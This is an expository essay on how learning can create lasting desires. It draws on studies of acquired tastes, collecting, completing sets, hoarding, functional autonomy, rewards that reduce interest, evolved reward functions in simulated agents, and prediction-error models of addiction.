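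The results for people are mixed. People have eaten so many meals that few flavours are new to them, and an experiment can add only a few more meals. Their ratings may also reflect what they believe about a food. In *Caffeine increases liking and consumption of novel-flavored yogurt*, people preferred a high-energy yogurt to a low-energy one, but perhaps only because the richer yogurt tasted better. The low-energy yogurt became more popular when people had it with caffeine. *Beyond Sensory Properties* treats coffee as a model case of learning from nutrients, but the coffee evidence does not support this. Caffeine is not a nutrient, and someone could learn to like coffee because it relieves withdrawal, without learning anything from calories.

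Likings based on caffeine seem to fade when the caffeine is removed. According to later accounts of *Acquisition and extinction of flavour preferences conditioned by caffeine in humans* (Yeomans, Jackson and colleagues, 2000), people's liking for a flavour fell when they kept drinking it without the caffeine. Thirsty rats that had learned to prefer a flavour given with caffeine lost the preference over twelve short sessions without caffeine. In a similar experiment, hungry rats showed no clear loss over eight sessions, and the researchers could not explain why.

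Preferences based on sugar last longer. Rats that have had a flavour with sugar, or with calories delivered to the stomach, can keep preferring it for an unusually long time after the sugar or calories stop. In people, combining a new flavour with a liked or disliked taste produces enduring changes, according to Yeomans, Mobini and Chambers in *Additive effects of flavour-caffeine and flavour-flavour pairings on liking for the smell*. So acquired tastes don't always resist extinction. Whether they do seems to depend on the reward, and perhaps on how hungry or thirsty the learner is.

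It is unclear whether a liking for chili would last without further reinforcement. The two chimpanzees kept their preference for months, and many people keep theirs for life, but people who eat chili continue to get food, and often company, with every spicy meal. Nobody seems to have tested whether the liking lasts without these rewards. Such a test would be hard to run because people would probably have to eat plain chilies alone for a long time, perhaps a year.

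### How a taste differs from a token

Flavour is part of what coffee drinkers enjoy, and they do not redeem it for anything else. The chimpanzee Moos, by contrast, brushed his poker chips to the floor and looked forward to grapes. *Why Do You Drink Caffeine?* reports the development of a questionnaire on people's motives for consuming caffeine, in which taste was equally and highly important to drinkers of coffee, tea and energy drinks.

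This difference could affect how long a desire lasts. In the temporal-difference rule, the learned value of the light falls towards 0 when food no longer follows it, because the light brings no reward of its own. Suppose instead that a drink's flavour has become pleasant, which counts as a reward of 0.4 per cup, and that the flavour and caffeine together gave a total reward of 1. If the caffeine stops and the learning rate is 0.5, the drink's learned value falls from 1 to 0.7, then 0.55, then about 0.48, but never below 0.4, because each cup still supplies the pleasure of the flavour, which helps keep the person drinking.

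A taste like this would be an end in Rigoli's sense, and it would have become one through ordinary learning. But the calculation holds only if the pleasure lasts. In the caffeine experiments it faded, at least for flavours that people had known for only a few days. It may not fade in someone who has drunk coffee for thirty years. Many people who give up caffeine keep drinking decaffeinated coffee, so their liking seems to have outlasted its reward, although the warmth, any milk and sugar, and the break from work may still reward them.

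Even established coffee drinkers may want coffee for more than its taste. *Effects of Habitual Caffeine Consumption and Deprivation on Wanting and Liking*, a conference presentation from the University of Sussex, compared 32 people who drank at least two cups of coffee a day with 32 who drank less than one. Both groups rated how much they wanted coffee and how much they liked it, and wanting exceeded liking by more in the heavy drinkers. Giving them caffeine beforehand made no difference. Relief from withdrawal may first teach people to like the flavour, but it does not seem to be the only reason regular drinkers want the next cup.

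## Collecting and hobbies

Coffee contains a drug, and chili is usually eaten as part of a meal, but a stamp collector gets a small piece of printed paper, often a used one. Some people collect for decades, and others sail or play the violin for as long. Because these hobbies can last longer than any habit studied in a laboratory, they have more time to continue after the rewards that started them have gone.

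### What collectors do

Collectors look for things of one kind, arrange them, and usually stop using them for their original purpose. *Hoarding revisited* (Pertusa, Lopez Gaston and Choudry, 2018), a review for psychiatrists, reports that more than 30 per cent of people collect, and that about 70 per cent of children collect or store objects by the age of six.

Polls differ widely on how many Britons collect things. The Independent's *More than half of Britons consider themselves collectors, poll finds* reports a survey of 2,000 people in which 57 per cent were keeping a collection and 83 per cent had kept one at some time. Stanley Gibbons Baldwin's and Hornby Hobbies' *The Collectors Report 2025* (2025) puts the share of British adults who collect at just over one in five. Businesses that sell collectables paid for both surveys and had little reason to want low figures. The surveys may differ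 mostly because they defined collecting differently, since the first counted candles and fridge magnets.

Some of what collectors do looks like conditioned reinforcement. A child whose grandfather praises her stamp album has a reason to value the next stamp. Searching could gain value in the same way. Someone who goes through boxes of old postcards at a fair usually finds nothing, but occasionally finds a card they have wanted for years. If finds are rewarding, the search before them should become rewarding too, and occasional finds should be enough to keep it rewarding. This would explain why collectors value the search, but not why they want the postcards.

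Financial gain explains little of why people collect. In the Royal Mint poll reported in The Independent, the average collection had cost £1,200, was worth £1,500 and had been going for 19 years. If the owners spread their spending evenly over that time, they gained roughly 2 per cent a year. Some must have sold an item at a large profit, which could work as an occasional reward, but most would have done about as well with a savings account.

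Other people's desires can quickly make an object worth having. *Sets*, a Tilburg University thesis (Evers, 2015), describes a 2009 promotion in which a Dutch supermarket gave away football stickers with the shopping. Similar stickers cost about 12 cents each in shops. Children harassed customers at the exits and stole stickers from each other and from their teachers, and the supermarket put up crush barriers. Because the other children wanted the stickers too, a child could trade them for different ones or gain some standing in the playground by having them, so for those weeks they were tokens much like money.

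### The last pen in the set

The desire to complete a set is harder to trace to a past reward. Evers gave 137 students three pens each and let them bid their own money on a fourth, which was red. The red pen would complete the set for students who had seen a set of four, but not for those who had seen a set of ten. The first group bid 29 cents on average, and the second bid 16 cents.

In another experiment, online participants imagined owning four mugs and said how much they wanted a fifth. Only the number of mugs in the full set varied.

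| Mugs in the full set | Desire for the fifth mug (0 to 100) | Average price offered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62.9 | $7.14 |
| 6 | 53.3 | $5.71 |
| 7 | 47.5 | $6.05 |
| 8 | 47.8 | $5.40 |
| 9 | 46.3 | $5.43 |
| 10 | 46.1 | $4.97 |

No group had any history of reward with the fifth mug, but the groups differed in how they saw the four they had. In a follow-up, people with four mugs out of five were more inclined to say they owned part of a set, while people with four out of ten leaned towards saying they owned four individual mugs. Those who saw their mugs as part of a set wanted the fifth mug more.

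Evers found the effect even with pictures that nobody would want. The screen showed five copies of an unpleasant picture and one covered square. Students could click on the square as often as they liked, and each click added about one percentage point to the chance of uncovering it. They clicked 51 times on average when uncovering the square would complete the set and 39 times when other squares would still be empty. They may simply have been curious about what was under the square. Evers thinks curiosity and the desire to complete a set could be two forms of one tendency, since both grow stronger when only a little is missing.

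A defender of conditioned reinforcement could reply that people have learned to value completeness because it has been rewarded. A pack of cards or a jigsaw is not much use with a piece missing, and adults praise children for finishing things. None of these experiments rules that out. But the learned value would then belong to a pattern that the learner recognises in unfamiliar objects, which is quite different from a rat learning to value a particular light.

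Completing a set may also appeal because it puts things in order. Reimann (2025), in *Collecting as a Brand Strategy*, summarises six studies with Clark Cao and Merrie Brucks on the desire for control. People who scored high on this desire were more likely to choose recordings of Beethoven's symphonies that brought them closer to a complete set over recordings that only made the collection bigger. The original paper, *Seeking Structure in Collections*, reports that the desire for control mattered less when a collection was far from complete. Reimann also notes that crowdfunding projects for collectables did unusually well after the Covid-19 pandemic began, when people had lost control over many things. This is the weakest part of the evidence, because being stuck at home could also explain it.

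Committed collectors do not always want to complete their sets. In interviews that Evers cites, they tended to widen the theme just before finishing, so that someone who had nearly every Spider-Man comic would start collecting the rest of Marvel's. These collectors seem to want something left to look for as much as they want the objects, which a theory based on the objects' value would not predict.

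### Working harder near the end

In 1934 the American psychologist Clark Hull found that rats in a straight alley ran faster as they got closer to the food. Kivetz, Urminsky and Zheng (2006) found the same pattern in customers of a university café, whose loyalty cards earned them a free coffee after they bought ten. Across 949 completed cards, the time between purchases shrank by about 20 per cent from the start of the card to the end. After collecting the free coffee, customers slowed down, then sped up towards the next one.

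The temporal-difference rule predicts most of this. If a free coffee is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, a card one purchase away from it is worth 0.9, and a card ten purchases away is worth only about 0.35. But the researchers also gave some customers a card with twelve spaces, two of them already stamped. These customers still had to buy ten coffees, so by this rule their card should have been worth as much as an ordinary one. The median time to fill the card was 10 days for customers with the two free stamps and 15 days for the others, according to Columbia Business School's summary of the research.

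Kivetz and colleagues explain this by the proportion of the task that remains. If a card has r spaces and n stamps, the distance to the goal is

d = (r − n) / r

If distance is the fraction of spaces still empty, an empty ten-space card starts at 1, and the twelve-space card with two free stamps starts at 10/12, or about 0.83. After five purchases the distances are 0.5 and about 0.42. The customer with the free stamps is closer by this measure until both cards are full, although both customers need the same number of purchases to earn a coffee. Kelleher's chimpanzees, which worked slowly when they had few poker chips and faster when they had nearly enough, would fit either explanation.

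Being close to a goal can make people work harder, but the extra effort ends once they reach it, as in the slowdown after each free coffee. If collectors depended on this effect alone, many would stop after one set.

### Hoarding disorder

Some people fill their homes with things until they cannot use the rooms. Psychiatrists have recognised this as a separate condition, hoarding disorder, since 2013. The American Psychiatric Association's *Hoarding disorder* puts its prevalence at about 2.6 per cent, so it is far rarer than collecting.

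Nordsletten and Mataix-Cols (2012), in *Hoarding versus collecting*, asked whether the proposed diagnosis of hoarding disorder would wrongly include ordinary collectors. Like people who hoard, collectors acquire many objects, grow attached to them and hate to part with them. According to Pertusa and colleagues, the criteria for clutter, distress and impairment exclude most collectors. Nordsletten and Mataix-Cols concluded that the diagnosis would not fit most collectors but might fit a minority of "extreme" ones. Albert, De Cori and colleagues (2015), in *Hoarding disorder*, described the differences that help clinicians distinguish hoarding from collecting.

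| | Ordinary collecting | Hoarding disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | A narrow range with a common theme | Many kinds with no theme |
| How people get them | Planned searches, mostly purchases | Little planning, both free and bought things |
| The home | Usable rooms, orderly display | Clutter that prevents normal use of rooms |
| Distress | Rare, and usually about something else, such as money | Required for the diagnosis |
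| Social life | High rates of marriage, friends through the hobby | Low rates of marriage, conflict and withdrawal |

Psychiatric News' *Hoarding* reports that people with hoarding disorder mostly keep the same sorts of things as everyone else, for similar reasons, but keep more of them. The uselessness of the objects is not among the criteria for the disorder. Judged by usefulness, a stamp collector's desire is odder than a hoarder's, since old newspapers and spare clothes might be needed later.

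Hoarding may also depend on negative reinforcement. In one model that Pertusa and colleagues describe, people keep things partly to avoid the anxiety of deciding what to throw away, and they feel relief each time they put off the decision. They also never learn that they would not have missed the thing, just as Kemp and Grace's dogs never learned that the shocks had stopped. The relief could keep the habit going even in someone who no longer enjoys the possessions.

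### Collecting after brain damage

Some people start to accumulate things after a brain injury. Anderson, Damasio and Damasio (2005), in *A neural basis for collecting behaviour in humans*, studied 86 people who had damage in a limited part of the brain and no history of abnormal collecting. A close relative of each person filled in a questionnaire. Thirteen people had begun to accumulate large amounts of useless things and continued despite their families' attempts to stop them.

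*Collecting Gone Amuck* (Medical Economics, 2009) quotes a case report on a retired bank clerk of 70 who had had a tumour removed from behind her forehead. Her husband recalled that she had always been reluctant to throw things away, but never enough to cause trouble. After the operation, she filled the house with things and ordered so many clothes from catalogues that he had to intercept the parcels and send them back.

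All 13 patients had damage to the mesial frontal region, the inner surface of the front of the brain where the two halves face each other. They did no worse than the other patients on tests of memory and planning, so general confusion does not explain their behaviour. Most of the deeper structures that drive rodents to gather and keep things were intact. Anderson and colleagues suggest that these structures produce an urge to acquire, that the frontal region normally adjusts this urge to the circumstances, and that people with damage there therefore collect indiscriminately.

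If this is right, people don't have to learn the urge to acquire from scratch. Scientific American's *Chronic Collectors* notes that about 70 animal species hoard, mostly food but sometimes useless objects such as beads. Learning would then mainly determine what a person collects, just as it determined which objects the Brelands' raccoon rubbed, namely coins. The study is less relevant to ordinary collectors than its title suggests, because the 13 patients were indiscriminate and most collectors are extremely choosy. Not every such patient is indiscriminate, though. *Forced collectionism after orbitofrontal damage* (Volle, Beato and colleagues, 2002) describes a man who collected only household appliances after frontal damage.

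### Allport's sailor

Allport (1937) thought psychologists were too keen to trace adult motives back to childhood needs. *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* gives the example of a sailor who came to love the sea while earning a living on it. He is now a rich banker and no longer needs a sailor's wages, but he still craves the sea, perhaps more than before. A musician who first practised because someone had sneered at his playing now loves the instrument for itself. A student takes a subject because it is compulsory or the class meets at a convenient hour, and ends up absorbed in it for life. Allport also gives the miser as an example.

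These are cases of functional autonomy. Allport compares such motives to a tree that grew from a seed but no longer gets nourishment from it.

The examples are persuasive but are anecdotes about imaginary people, and Allport's experimental evidence is mostly about habits. In one study, rats with an irritating coating on their ears learned to scratch and clean them. A month later, their ears looked healthy under a microscope, but the rats were still cleaning them far more than other rats did. Nobody checked whether the habit was permanent, and the scratching doesn't show that the rats wanted to scratch.

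Allport's contemporary William McDougall objected that if practice turned means into ends, the skills people practise most should become their strongest desires. People get dressed every day, but hardly anyone longs to do it. Allport accepted the point and changed the theory. He argued that a skill motivates a person only while it is imperfect. Learner drivers are eager to drive, but once they can do it without thinking, they drive to get somewhere. Art and science stay interesting because nobody perfects them. This would also fit the collector who widens the theme of a collection when it is one comic short of complete.

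Allport supported this with experiments from the 1920s in which people tended to go back to interrupted tasks and remembered them better than finished ones. In a 2025 meta-analysis, Ghibellini and Meier also found that people tend to resume unfinished tasks, but they found no general advantage in memory for them.

### Slow to fade, or still rewarded?

In 1942 the American psychologist David McClelland proposed that functional autonomy was slow extinction. On this view the sailor's craving depends on past rewards, like any other habit, and is slowly fading. Irregular rewards would make it fade even more slowly. The textbook chapter *Resistance to Extinction* describes one explanation, from Mowrer and Jones, that extinction requires the learner to tell the new situation from the old one. Someone who has often gone weeks without a reward will be slow to notice that the rewards have stopped for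 good.

Suppose a person pursues a hobby once a week for forty years after its original reward has ended, or about 2,080 sessions, and still has half the original desire. Under the temporal-difference rule, desire would fade this slowly only with a learning rate of about 0.0003. But the same rate governs how fast desire grows, so the person would have needed about 2,000 rewarded sessions to reach half strength. Real learning is not so symmetrical, and O'Reilly and colleagues' model can leave a signal with some value indefinitely. Still, slow extinction alone seems a strained explanation for a lifelong hobby that someone took up in a few months.

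This explanation works much better for the banker, because he is no longer at sea. Extinction requires unrewarded encounters, and he has none at his desk in the city. His craving could be as strong after thirty years simply because nothing has happened to change it.

Critics have also suggested that a less obvious reward still sustains the motive. The banker's friends may admire his stories, or he may miss the exercise and the company. As with the tool theory of money, defenders of this view can always propose another reward.

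Distinguishing these explanations would require the banker to make many more unpaid voyages. If his enthusiasm is slowly extinguishing, it should decline as the voyages add up, regardless of how many years they take. If hidden rewards sustain it, it should last until he sails without them, for example alone and after promising never to talk about the trip. Allport would expect him to keep wanting to sail after many unpaid voyages and without the hidden rewards.

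Even then, the critics could say that sailing rewards him because he enjoys it. The dispute is then partly about words, because an activity that gives pleasure every time, whatever else happens, is an end in Rigoli's sense and is also still rewarded. It would be more useful to know where the pleasure comes from.

### Curiosity, skill and control

Some of the pleasure may need no learning. In 1953 the psychologist Robert Butler shut rhesus monkeys in a box with two small doors of different colours. The monkeys learned to push the correct door, although their only reward was to look out at the laboratory for thirty seconds. The view was no better a sign of food than the many other things they ignored.

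Babies enjoy being in control from very early on. In 1972 John Watson and Craig Ramey gave eight-week-old babies a mobile over the cot that turned whenever they pressed their heads on a pillow. The babies pressed more and more over two weeks, and their mothers reported a lot of smiling and cooing. Other babies, whose mobile turned by itself, saw much the same movement but did not press more. At eight weeks a baby has had little chance to learn that control brings other rewards.

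In 1959, the Harvard psychologist Robert White argued that animals and people have a basic interest in dealing effectively with their surroundings. This explains better than conditioned reinforcement why most pianists would get bored with an easy piece that reliably gets applause and want to learn something harder. If they played only for applause, the easy piece should stay attractive, and they would have little reason to give up a sure reward for an uncertain one.

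But an interest in skill does not explain why one person takes up the piano and another restores tractors. It is also unlikely that everyone who loves the piano happened to find the activity that suited them best. Learning seems to determine which activity a person becomes interested in, and inborn rewards then help to maintain that interest. Such a hobby can last for life without anything like functional autonomy, because each session brings something new to learn.

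This explanation fits difficult hobbies better than stamp collecting. Collectors do become experts, and a new find is a novelty, but a person needs very little skill to want the last pen in a set of four.

### Pleasure after fear

Like chili, hobbies such as parachuting and long-distance running are unpleasant at first. Richard Solomon, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, thought that repetition could make them attractive without any outside reward. In 1974, he and John Corbit proposed that every strong feeling sets off an opposite one, which starts later and lasts longer, and that a person feels the sum of the two at any moment. With repetition, the first feeling stays much the same while the opposite one grows stronger, though it weakens again with disuse.

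Suppose a first parachute jump produces fear of −10 and an after-reaction of +2. The jumper feels −8 in the air and +2 on the ground. After fifty jumps, the fear is still −10 but the after-reaction has grown to +7, so the jumper feels only −3 in the air and +7 for some time after landing. The jump has become worth doing, although the jumper has not learned to associate it with anything.

| | In the air | After landing |
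|---|---|---|
| First jump | −10 + 2 = −8 | +2 |
| Fiftieth jump | −10 + 7 = −3 | +7 |

Solomon relied on observations of military parachutists. Beginners looked terrified in the air and stunned when they landed, and began to chatter only after some minutes. Experienced jumpers were tense beforehand and then elated, sometimes for hours. Solomon and his colleagues had seen a similar pattern in dogs. At first, a shock raised a dog's heart rate sharply, and afterwards the rate dipped slightly below normal. After many shocks, the rise was small and the dip was deeper and longer.

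The dogs are better evidence than the parachutists in one respect, because the dogs could not drop out. People who hate parachuting rarely make fifty jumps, so the experienced group may have enjoyed it more from the beginning. They have also gained skill, friends and a reputation for courage. Researchers could test the theory against these alternatives by asking experienced runners to stop for several months. If the theory is right, Solomon's after-reaction should shrink, so the runners' first runs back should feel worse, and they should feel less good afterwards. They would largely keep their reputation for running over that time, but their loss of fitness would make the result harder to interpret.

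Solomon's explanation differs from Rozin's benign masochism, in which the pleasure comes during the burn of chili and depends on knowing it is harmless. Solomon's also explains little about gentle hobbies such as stamp collecting, which involve nothing unpleasant to recover from.

### When payment reduces interest

If pairing something with reward made people want it more, paying people for a hobby should make them keener on it. In 1971 the psychologist Edward Deci tested this with 24 students and a wooden puzzle that most students liked. Each student came for three sessions, and in the second Deci paid half of them a dollar for each puzzle they solved. In the middle of every session he left the room for eight minutes. The students could read magazines or carry on with the puzzle, and someone secretly timed how long they spent on the puzzle.

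In the third session, when nobody was paid, the students who had earned money spent about 50 seconds less of their free time on the puzzle than in the first session. The other students spent about 28 seconds more. This was weak evidence, because each group had only twelve students and the result fell short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett found a clearer effect in 1973. They chose 51 nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some of them a certificate with a gold seal and a ribbon for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise, and gave the rest nothing. One to two weeks later, the pens were back in the classroom and the children could play with whatever they liked.

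| What the child got for drawing | Share of free time later spent drawing |
|---|---|
| A promised certificate | 8.6% |
| A surprise certificate | 18.1% |
| No certificate | 16.7% |

The first two groups did the same activity and then received the same reward. They differed only in the promise, so the loss of interest cannot have come from pairing the activity with the reward.

More than a hundred further experiments led to a long argument about how general the effect is. Judy Cameron and David Pierce combined 96 of them in 1994 and concluded that rewards do not usually reduce interest. Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan objected that this analysis had mixed interesting tasks with dull ones, in which people had little interest to lose. In their own meta-analysis of 128 experiments in 1999, rewards such as money and prizes reduced the time people later chose to spend on a task by about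 a third of a standard deviation, while praise increased it by about as much.

Cameron, Katherine Banko and Pierce replied in 2001 with an analysis of 145 experiments. They still called the general claim that rewards reduce interest a myth, but by then the two sides disagreed less about the results than about how to describe them. Like the other side, Cameron and colleagues found that people lost some interest in an interesting task when they were promised a prize more or less regardless of how well they did it. With dull tasks, rewards increased later interest.

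### Why a reward can add desire or remove it

The temporal-difference rule can explain a rise in interest, but it does not easily explain the loss. Under the rule, when the certificates stop, the learned value of drawing should fall only to the level set by the pleasure of drawing itself, as in the example of coffee without caffeine. It should not fall below the level in children who got no certificate. But the children who were promised a certificate drew only half as much as those who got none.

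Lepper and colleagues thought the children had reached a conclusion about themselves. A child who draws to get a certificate may decide that drawing is something one does for certificates. Deci put more weight on the feeling of being controlled by someone else. On either account, the promise turns drawing from an end into a means, which no longer serves a purpose once there is no certificate to earn.

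Disappointment is a simpler possible explanation. Rats switched from a large reward to a small one often work less for it than rats that have only ever had the small one, though the effect usually wears off. Children who had been promised a certificate might likewise find drawing dull without one, while those who got a surprise certificate had not expected one. Most of the experiments cannot separate these explanations, because they offer one reward and then measure how children use their free time only once or twice. Measuring this over many weeks without rewards would help, because disappointment should fade, but a child's new idea of what drawing is for might last.

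Both explanations apply only to people who already liked the activity. Allport mentions factory workers who sped up for a bonus and kept up the faster pace after the bonus ended, which looks like the opposite of Deci's result. These workers probably didn't enjoy the work much to begin with. The student in Allport's other example, who chose a class for its convenient hour, didn't have much interest in the subject either, but the hour suited him, so he attended long enough to find out that he liked it.

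Much of a reward's effect also depends on whether the person sees it as payment. Caffeine makes people like a drink's flavour, though nobody offers it as a reason to drink. A collector's finds come from the search itself, and a pianist praised for playing a piece well learns that the practice is working. But a child promised a prize for drawing a picture also learns that someone thought a prize was needed to get them to draw.

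## Whether such desires are faults in learning

People sometimes say that the brain is misfiring when someone has a passion for stamps or spicy food. They may mean that the desire does not help anyone survive, that the learning system is no longer doing what natural selection shaped it to do, or that the desire is bad for the person who has it. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

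Persisting with something at a very high cost is not always seen as a fault. In 1934 the Soviet authorities arrested the Russian poet Osip Mandelstam over a poem mocking Stalin and sent him into exile, where he went on writing poetry. They arrested him again in 1938, and he died in a transit camp that December. *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (Redish, 2021) mentions him alongside Kerri Strug, the American gymnast who vaulted on a sprained ankle at the 1996 Olympics. People admire both of them for carrying on.

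Poetry did not help Mandelstam survive and probably shortened his life, but nothing suggests that his learning was faulty. Whether the desire was bad for him depends on what makes a life go well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes one theory on which people are well off to the extent that they get what they want. On that theory, writing poems in exile added to his well-being. If only pleasure counts, his enjoyment of writing has to be weighed against the misery that followed. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought that only desires that would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", a thorough confrontation with the facts, should count. Mandelstam's desire might well have survived it, since he knew the facts better than most.

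A desire can also do harm without any dysfunction. Giorgio Ascoli and Kevin McCabe, in their reply to Lea and Webley, point out that food was scarce for most of human evolution, so wanting more than one needed would have been an advantage. Yet laboratory rats fed about 60 per cent of what they would freely eat live about 30 per cent longer. An appetite that works as it did in the past may therefore shorten lives where food is plentiful. Jerome Wakefield argued that a disorder must be both harmful and a dysfunction. Redish gives synaesthesia, in which a person may see colours on hearing sounds, as an example of a harmless dysfunction.

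### Why a learner should be able to want new things

Animals need rewards because they can't foresee every consequence of their actions and choose whatever leads to the most offspring. The signs of food and danger also differ from place to place, so genes cannot specify in advance which bush has berries or that a trainer's click means food. An animal that can attach value to almost any sight or sound will learn whichever signs matter where it lives, but it will also sometimes attach value to things that turn out to be useless.

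Stored values also reduce the planning an agent has to do. In a simulated world of 36 squares, where an agent can be hungry or not and thirsty or not and has six possible actions, checking every sequence of ten actions would mean comparing 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, sequences. A learner with stored values needs one number for each action in each situation, or 36 × 2 × 2 × 6 = 864 in total, and compares only six of them at each step. A clever planner could avoid much of the work because many routes lead to the same square, but it would still have to compute what the other learner looks up.

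Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, used a world like this to find out which built-in rewards serve a learner best. Food was in one corner and water in another, and their locations changed between lives but not within a life. Eating stopped an agent's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger added a point to its fitness, which stood for reproductive success. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After a drink, thirst had a one in ten chance of returning at each step.

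The obvious reward for such an agent is fitness itself, with a higher number whenever it is not hungry. Singh and colleagues compared 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and thirst, over lives of 75,000 steps. This one produced the most fitness:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

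The agents were hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. A hungry agent gets 0.04 more at each step if it is not thirsty, so drinking is rewarded at once. An agent rewarded only for eating learns the value of water slowly, because that value has to pass back from the food to a drink taken many steps earlier. With enough time, the learning method that Singh and colleagues used would find good behaviour under either reward, but an agent with a limited lifetime does better with the reward that lets it learn faster.

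Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, but the size of the penalty also mattered a great deal. When being free of thirst was too rewarding, agents drank often and did not eat enough. A desire for water as strong as some people's desire for money would have had this effect. Selection in this world would therefore favour a weak reward for something that adds nothing to fitness directly.

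In a second world, the food was inside boxes, and an agent had to open a box and eat the food before it escaped. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalized a hungry agent slightly less when a box was half open. Agents with this reward function opened boxes for the first half of their lives without any benefit, but they were ready to eat the food when it arrived. Agents rewarded only for fitness still had to learn then what the boxes were for.

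However, Singh and colleagues found these rewards by having a computer try every option, which is not how evolution works. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) describes a more natural design, in which agents inherit a reward function from a parent, and births and deaths depend on each agent's age and energy. The rewards in the 2009 simulations were also built in, whereas people learn to want stamps. The values that agents learned in those simulations instead recorded where the food and water were in each world.

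The simulations also did not test what happens when a useful thing stops being useful. An agent moved to a world where thirst no longer prevented eating would probably learn to stay beside the food, because in the table the penalty for thirst is tiny compared with the reward for a meal. The simulations explain why animals might be curious or playful, but not why strong desires would persist without any benefit.

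### When prediction cannot cancel a reward

In normal learning, the prediction error shrinks to zero as a reward becomes predictable, so the value of a signal for food levels off. Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), proposed that addictive drugs prevent this levelling off. Cocaine raises dopamine directly. If dopamine carries the prediction error, every dose produces a positive error, however well the user expected it. In slightly simplified form, the model replaces the usual error with

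prediction error = the larger of r + γV(next) − V(now) + D and D

where D is the drug's direct effect on dopamine. Suppose that food and a drug both bring an ordinary reward of 1, that nothing follows either, that α is 0.5, and that D is 0.1 for the drug.

| Times received | Learned value before food | Learned value before the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 1.08 |
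| 20 | 1.00 | 1.83 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 5.83 |

The runaway growth depends on the assumption that the error is never smaller than D. If the drug only added 0.1 to the ordinary error, the value would settle at 1.1, where an ordinary error of −0.1 would cancel the drug's effect. With the minimum, each dose adds at least 0.05 to the value, however many the person has taken.

An agent in this model will still give up the drug for a large enough alternative, but the more often it has taken the drug, the larger the alternative must be and the less the drug's price affects its choices. Redish suggested that this may be why treatment programmes that give people vouchers for not taking drugs have only partly succeeded. He thought it highly unlikely that the drug's value grows without limit, since the body adapts to drugs. In a version of the model where dopamine lost 1 per cent of its effect with each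 dose, the results were similar but the values stayed finite.

Later experiments went against the model for most animals. If every dose produces an error, a rat should learn about a new signal even when an old one already predicts the drug, so blocking should not occur with drugs. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007), in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, tested this and found that rats did show blocking. In 2010 Marks and colleagues trained rats on two levers that gave equal doses of cocaine, then removed one and reduced the dose from the other. According to the model, the remaining lever should have kept gaining value, but the rats' behaviour did not fit that prediction.

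The model's predictions about dopamine were more accurate. It implies that an experienced animal should have one burst of dopamine at the signal and another when it receives the drug, and researchers have found both, although in different parts of the nucleus accumbens. In 2014 Jaffe and colleagues also found a group of rats that behaved as Redish had predicted. All their rats showed blocking with food. Most also showed it with nicotine, but the rats that responded most strongly to nicotine did not. Only a minority of the people and animals that take drugs become addicted, so Redish suggests that the model may describe this minority.

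Even then, it would not describe every addiction. A teenager who starts smoking because he thinks it will attract girls has made a mistake in planning, but his brain may store values normally. By 2008 Redish and his colleagues had come to see addiction as a symptom with many possible causes. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* argues that models based on prediction errors treat addiction as a pathological compulsion and may not fit people's experience of it.

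Stamps do not act on dopamine neurons as cocaine does. Under the ordinary rule, their learned value should level off at whatever reward they bring and fall if that reward stops. But things other than drugs may also interfere with this correction. In a model of gambling that Redish and colleagues published in 2007, a win raises the value of the game, while the agent classifies a loss as belonging to a different kind of situation, so losses do little to lower the value that wins created. Gamblers who blame a loss on the wrong table or an unlucky day may be doing the same.

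### Wanting something for its own sake

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Timothy Schroeder defines desiring something for its own sake as having a brain that uses the idea of that thing to drive reward-based learning. On this definition, a football fan wants her team to win if news of a win produces a learning signal that strengthens whatever came before. Pleasure and effort usually accompany a desire, but Schroeder regards them as its effects.

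Schroeder thinks association can create such desires. A baby wants a full stomach and a dry bottom, and its mother's presence often comes before both. If the baby has noticed the connection, it may want her there as a means to them. But the same learning can also make her presence rewarding in itself, even if the baby hasn't noticed the connection. If so, it is odd to call a love of stamps a fault merely because it began through association.

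The theory does not require a desire to have any survival value, so people can want money, minor keys or blue pottery for their own sake. However, Schroeder requires that something wanted for its own sake could still produce the reward signal without its links to other things. By that standard, the Germans who burned worthless banknotes in 1923 had not wanted the notes for their own sake. Someone who is still thrilled by a coin that buys nothing might want the coin for its own sake. Aesthetic preferences should meet the standard more easily, since a melody usually isn't a sign of some further reward.

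Many people will feel that Schroeder's theory leaves out the most important parts of desire. It implies that a creature that could neither move nor feel could still want sunny days, as long as it could represent them and learn in the right way. Schroeder can reply that science sometimes shows a familiar thing to have an unexpected nature. But a review of his 2004 book *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that he derives desire from learning by conflating two meanings of "reward": whatever strengthens behaviour, and the everyday sense of being given something one wants.

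The review also points out that Schroeder treats hunger as serving a deeper desire to keep blood sugar and similar quantities steady. On this view, a hungry child who reaches for a bread roll wants it only as a means, although food is a standard example of something people and animals want for itself. The neuroscience has problems too, because dopamine neurons also respond to novelty and uncertainty, and about 14 per cent of those in the midbrain fire in response to unpleasant events such as pain.

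Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, keeps the link with learning but identifies desire with the brain's expectation of reward. In Pober's example, Homer loved Milky Way bars as a child. Years later he buys one and his mouth waters, but he finds it much too sweet. On Schroeder's theory, Homer had not wanted a Milky Way since childhood, because eating one no longer brought him any reward. Pober thinks Homer obviously did want it. A desire has to move a person to act before the reward arrives, when the brain has only an expectation of it. If Pober is right, an old stored value can be enough for a real desire, at least until the person tries the thing again.

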